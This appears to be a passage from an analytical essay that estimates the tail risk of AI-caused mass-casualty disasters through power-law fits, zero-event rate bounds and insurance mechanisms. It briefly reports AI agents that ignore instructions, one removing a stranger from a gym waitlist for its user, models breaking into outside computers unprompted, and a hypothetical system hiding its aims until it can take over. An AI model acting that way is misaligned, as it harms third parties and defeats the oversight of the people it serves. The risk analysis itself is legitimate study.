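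RiskNet also shows how much incident counts depend on how reports are grouped. Zhang and colleagues first merged any two reports linked through a third, which put more than 260,000 reports into one incident. They then required a new report to match every report already in the group. On a test set with 351 known incidents, the stricter rule produced 476, so it tends to split real events. A similar choice about how to group deaths could turn thousands of small events into one catastrophe, or the reverse.

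The severity labels are also poorly suited to fitting a curve. They use the four risk levels of the European Union's AI Act, which classifies uses of AI by how dangerous they could be, not by the harm done. The model that labelled the full data set matched the reference risk levels only 54% of the time.

Some newer counts use social media posts rather than journalists' reports. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, collects posts on X in which people describe AI systems that deceive them or ignore instructions. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports more than 1,600 such incidents in 2026, most from programmers and few seriously harmful. In one, an assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place. A count like this may show a trend in frequency, but it also rises when more people use AI or post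 about it. It contains almost no information about β for deaths.

A usable record would include a range for the deaths in each event, how AI contributed, and any shared fault. Analysts could then apply different rules to the same data. But they would need about 50 events above a threshold to fit the curve reliably, and AI's record contains far fewer than 50 events with at least 100 deaths.

### Smaller disasters should come first

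A power law still makes a prediction that we can check without a fit. If AI disasters follow one, many smaller disasters should happen for each very large one. Ten million deaths is 10,000 times 1,000, so with β = 0.53 the expected number of disasters that kill at least 1,000 people for each one that kills at least ten million is

10,000^0.53 ≈ 130

If the mix of disasters stays the same over time, the first one to kill 1,000 people is no more likely than any later one to be enormous. It therefore has less than a 1% chance of killing ten million. With β = 0.34, Corral's estimate for epidemics, the chance is about 1 in 23, or 4%.

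| Source of the curve | Disasters with 1,000 deaths for each with ten million | Chance that the first is that large |
|---|---|---|
| Wars, β = 0.53 | 130 | 0.8% |
| Epidemics, β = 0.34 | 23 | 4% |
| Scrooge Mcduck's markets, April 2025 | 4.6 | 22% |

The last row uses the rates that market prices implied for the two death tolls. These rates give a much flatter curve, which makes it far less certain that a smaller disaster would come first as a warning, though it probably still would.

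The figure for wars is slightly too low because Clauset's power law applies only from 7,061 battle deaths upward, and wars just below that size are rarer than the curve implies. Using the actual share of wars above 7,061 deaths raises the chance from 0.8% to about 1.2%.

Even if smaller disasters come first, a much larger one could follow soon after. With β = 0.53, there is a 7% chance that at least one of the first ten disasters kills ten million people, and with β = 0.34 the chance is 36%. If disasters became frequent, ten of them could happen within a few years.

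The record so far weakly fits the prediction. AI has contributed to many single deaths, perhaps one event with more than 100 deaths, and none with millions. But with β = 0.53, an event that kills more than 100 people has about a 70% chance of killing fewer than 1,000, so a single event in that range is almost no evidence either way. People who expect a spike also predict small accidents now, so the two sides disagree only about future events.

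### What four years without a large disaster can show

No known event has killed 1,000 people through AI's own conduct since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If such disasters happen at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r). That chance falls to 5% when

r = ln(20) / 4 ≈ 0.75

Four years without an AI-caused disaster cap the rate at about 0.75 per year with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a gap that long would have had less than a 5% chance. The curve predicts 130 disasters for each one with ten million deaths, so the cap for disasters that large is about 0.6% per year. With β = 0.34 the cap is about 3%, and with the traders' curve it is about 16%.

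The cap is only an upper limit on the rate, and an estimate depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. Treating every rate as equally likely at the start gives an average rate of 0.25 per year, while the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives 0.125. With β = 0.53, these rates imply annual risks of about 0.2% and 0.1% for ten million deaths.

The absence of an AI-caused mass-casualty event so far is also compatible with quite pessimistic forecasts. Traders in Scrooge Mcduck's market gave a 60% chance of at least 1,000 deaths before 2040, which implies a rate of one such disaster every 16 years. At that rate, there is a 78% chance of going four years without one, so the record so far is very weak evidence against the forecast.

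The result also depends on the counting rule. If the bombing of Iran counts as a single AI-caused event with over 1,000 deaths, the record contains one such event instead of none, and the upper bound on the rate rises from 0.75 to about 1.2 per year.

The calculation assumes that the rate of disasters is constant, which is doubtful for a technology that is improving and spreading this fast. If the rate doubled every year, four years without a disaster would still be consistent with a current rate of up to 2.2 per year, three times the original cap.

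The cap of 0.6% for ten million deaths applies only to disasters that grow from the same process as the smaller ones, so it does not limit the risk from a spike. Michael Dickens's estimate of a 6% chance of extinction within ten years is about 0.6% per year. Even if that risk had been present throughout the past four years, humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving them. Most people who expect a spike think the risk was close to zero until recently, in which case the lack of disasters so far is not evidence against one.

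### How insurers handle a tail without losses

Insurers have to price AI disasters before there is a record of them. Much of their exposure is what they call silent coverage, under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurers haven't priced this risk and that some have begun to exclude it.

An insurer facing a new hazard usually offers limited cover, collects data on losses, and expands the cover as its models improve. Trout and colleagues think this won't work for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because agents change faster than loss data accumulate. They also see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. In 2022 a typical case was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

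One proposal is for insurers to use test results in place of loss data. An insurer would measure how often a system fails, pay experts to attack it, and set the premium accordingly. This is a sensible way to price ordinary errors, but it is less useful for the largest losses, which come from many systems failing together. A test of one customer's system can't show how many others have the same weakness. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

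Insurers face a similar grouping problem. Aggregation clauses in their contracts determine whether related losses count as one event, and so how much the insurer pays. Trout and colleagues suggest that new AI policies should state what makes losses a single event. They would also let insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by a model supplier's failure, which removes a large part of the tail from ordinary policies.

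They would cover the most extreme losses in other ways. AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Companies could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Governments could pay for losses above some limit, as the US government does for terrorism. Someone would still have to judge how likely an extreme disaster is under any of these arrangements.

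*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. This problem is worse when the tail is heavier, meaning the exponent β is lower. Suppose an AI company can pay at most $100 billion, and its accidents cause between $1 billion and $10 trillion in damage. If β for dollar damage is 0.55, as in the nuclear record after 1979, the company would pay only about 12% of the expected damage. If β is 1.4, it would pay about 90%.

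Trout recommends that governments require the largest developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised mutual. The mutual would have reason to inspect its members and fund safety research, because all of them would pay for any member's disaster. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, though the argument doesn't depend on that. A greater weakness is that no insurer can pay out after human extinction. Insurance can reduce that risk only by making developers more careful about smaller disasters, and only if the same precautions help with both.

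Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing scenario writers with underwriters. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past losses gives the last two groups a probability of zero. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters can try to price it.

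### Whether a smaller disaster would change the curve

If smaller disasters come first, people may learn from them and prevent some of the larger ones. Suppose that each disaster with at least 1,000 deaths prompts reforms that make later ones a further 2% less likely to reach ten million deaths. With β = 0.53, the chance that any disaster ever reaches ten million is then about 32%, however long AI remains in use. Without the reforms, such a disaster would eventually be almost certain. With β = 0.34, the chance is about 89% even with the reforms, because a disaster that large is likely to happen before enough reforms have accumulated to prevent it.

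Industries have learned this way before. Trout and colleagues describe a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply. In 1894, insurers founded a laboratory to study the new hazards of electricity. In both cases the accidents were small and frequent, and investigators could establish their causes.

The response to Minab is less encouraging. More than 120 members of the US House of Representatives asked whether AI had chosen the school, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes draft laws that would force the Pentagon to release its report. But in practice the response has mostly been to add more AI. Palantir built new tools to recheck the intelligence behind each target, and the Pentagon announced a programme for AI agents. These may well prevent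 another strike based on an outdated database, since software can compare old and new images quickly, but they also increase the military's reliance on the same systems.

The political response may depend less on the number of deaths than on whether people blame AI. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computers on their own. No one died, yet Senator Bernie Sanders soon proposed prison sentences for developers who built superintelligent AI. More than 150 people died at Minab, and their deaths led mainly to arguments about military intelligence.

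This is especially a problem for pandemics, which are among the most likely ways for ten million people to die. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, investigators might never find the attacker's conversations with the model, especially if it ran on a private computer. Governments might then prepare better for pandemics, which would save lives, but they would have little reason to change how companies build AI. They might even speed up AI development to find vaccines.

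Lessons from one kind of AI disaster also don't carry over easily to another. Better driver monitoring prevents car crashes, but it doesn't protect against engineered viruses or a system that hides its aims until it can win. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterward, so precautions against one have to come from foresight or from smaller failures of the same kind.

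Prevention could save many lives and still give AI's curve a heavier tail. Nuclear accidents also had a heavier tail after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. If AI companies and governments learn mainly from crashes, faulty targeting and cyberattacks, those disasters will become rarer, and takeovers and engineered pandemics will make up a larger share of the disasters that remain.
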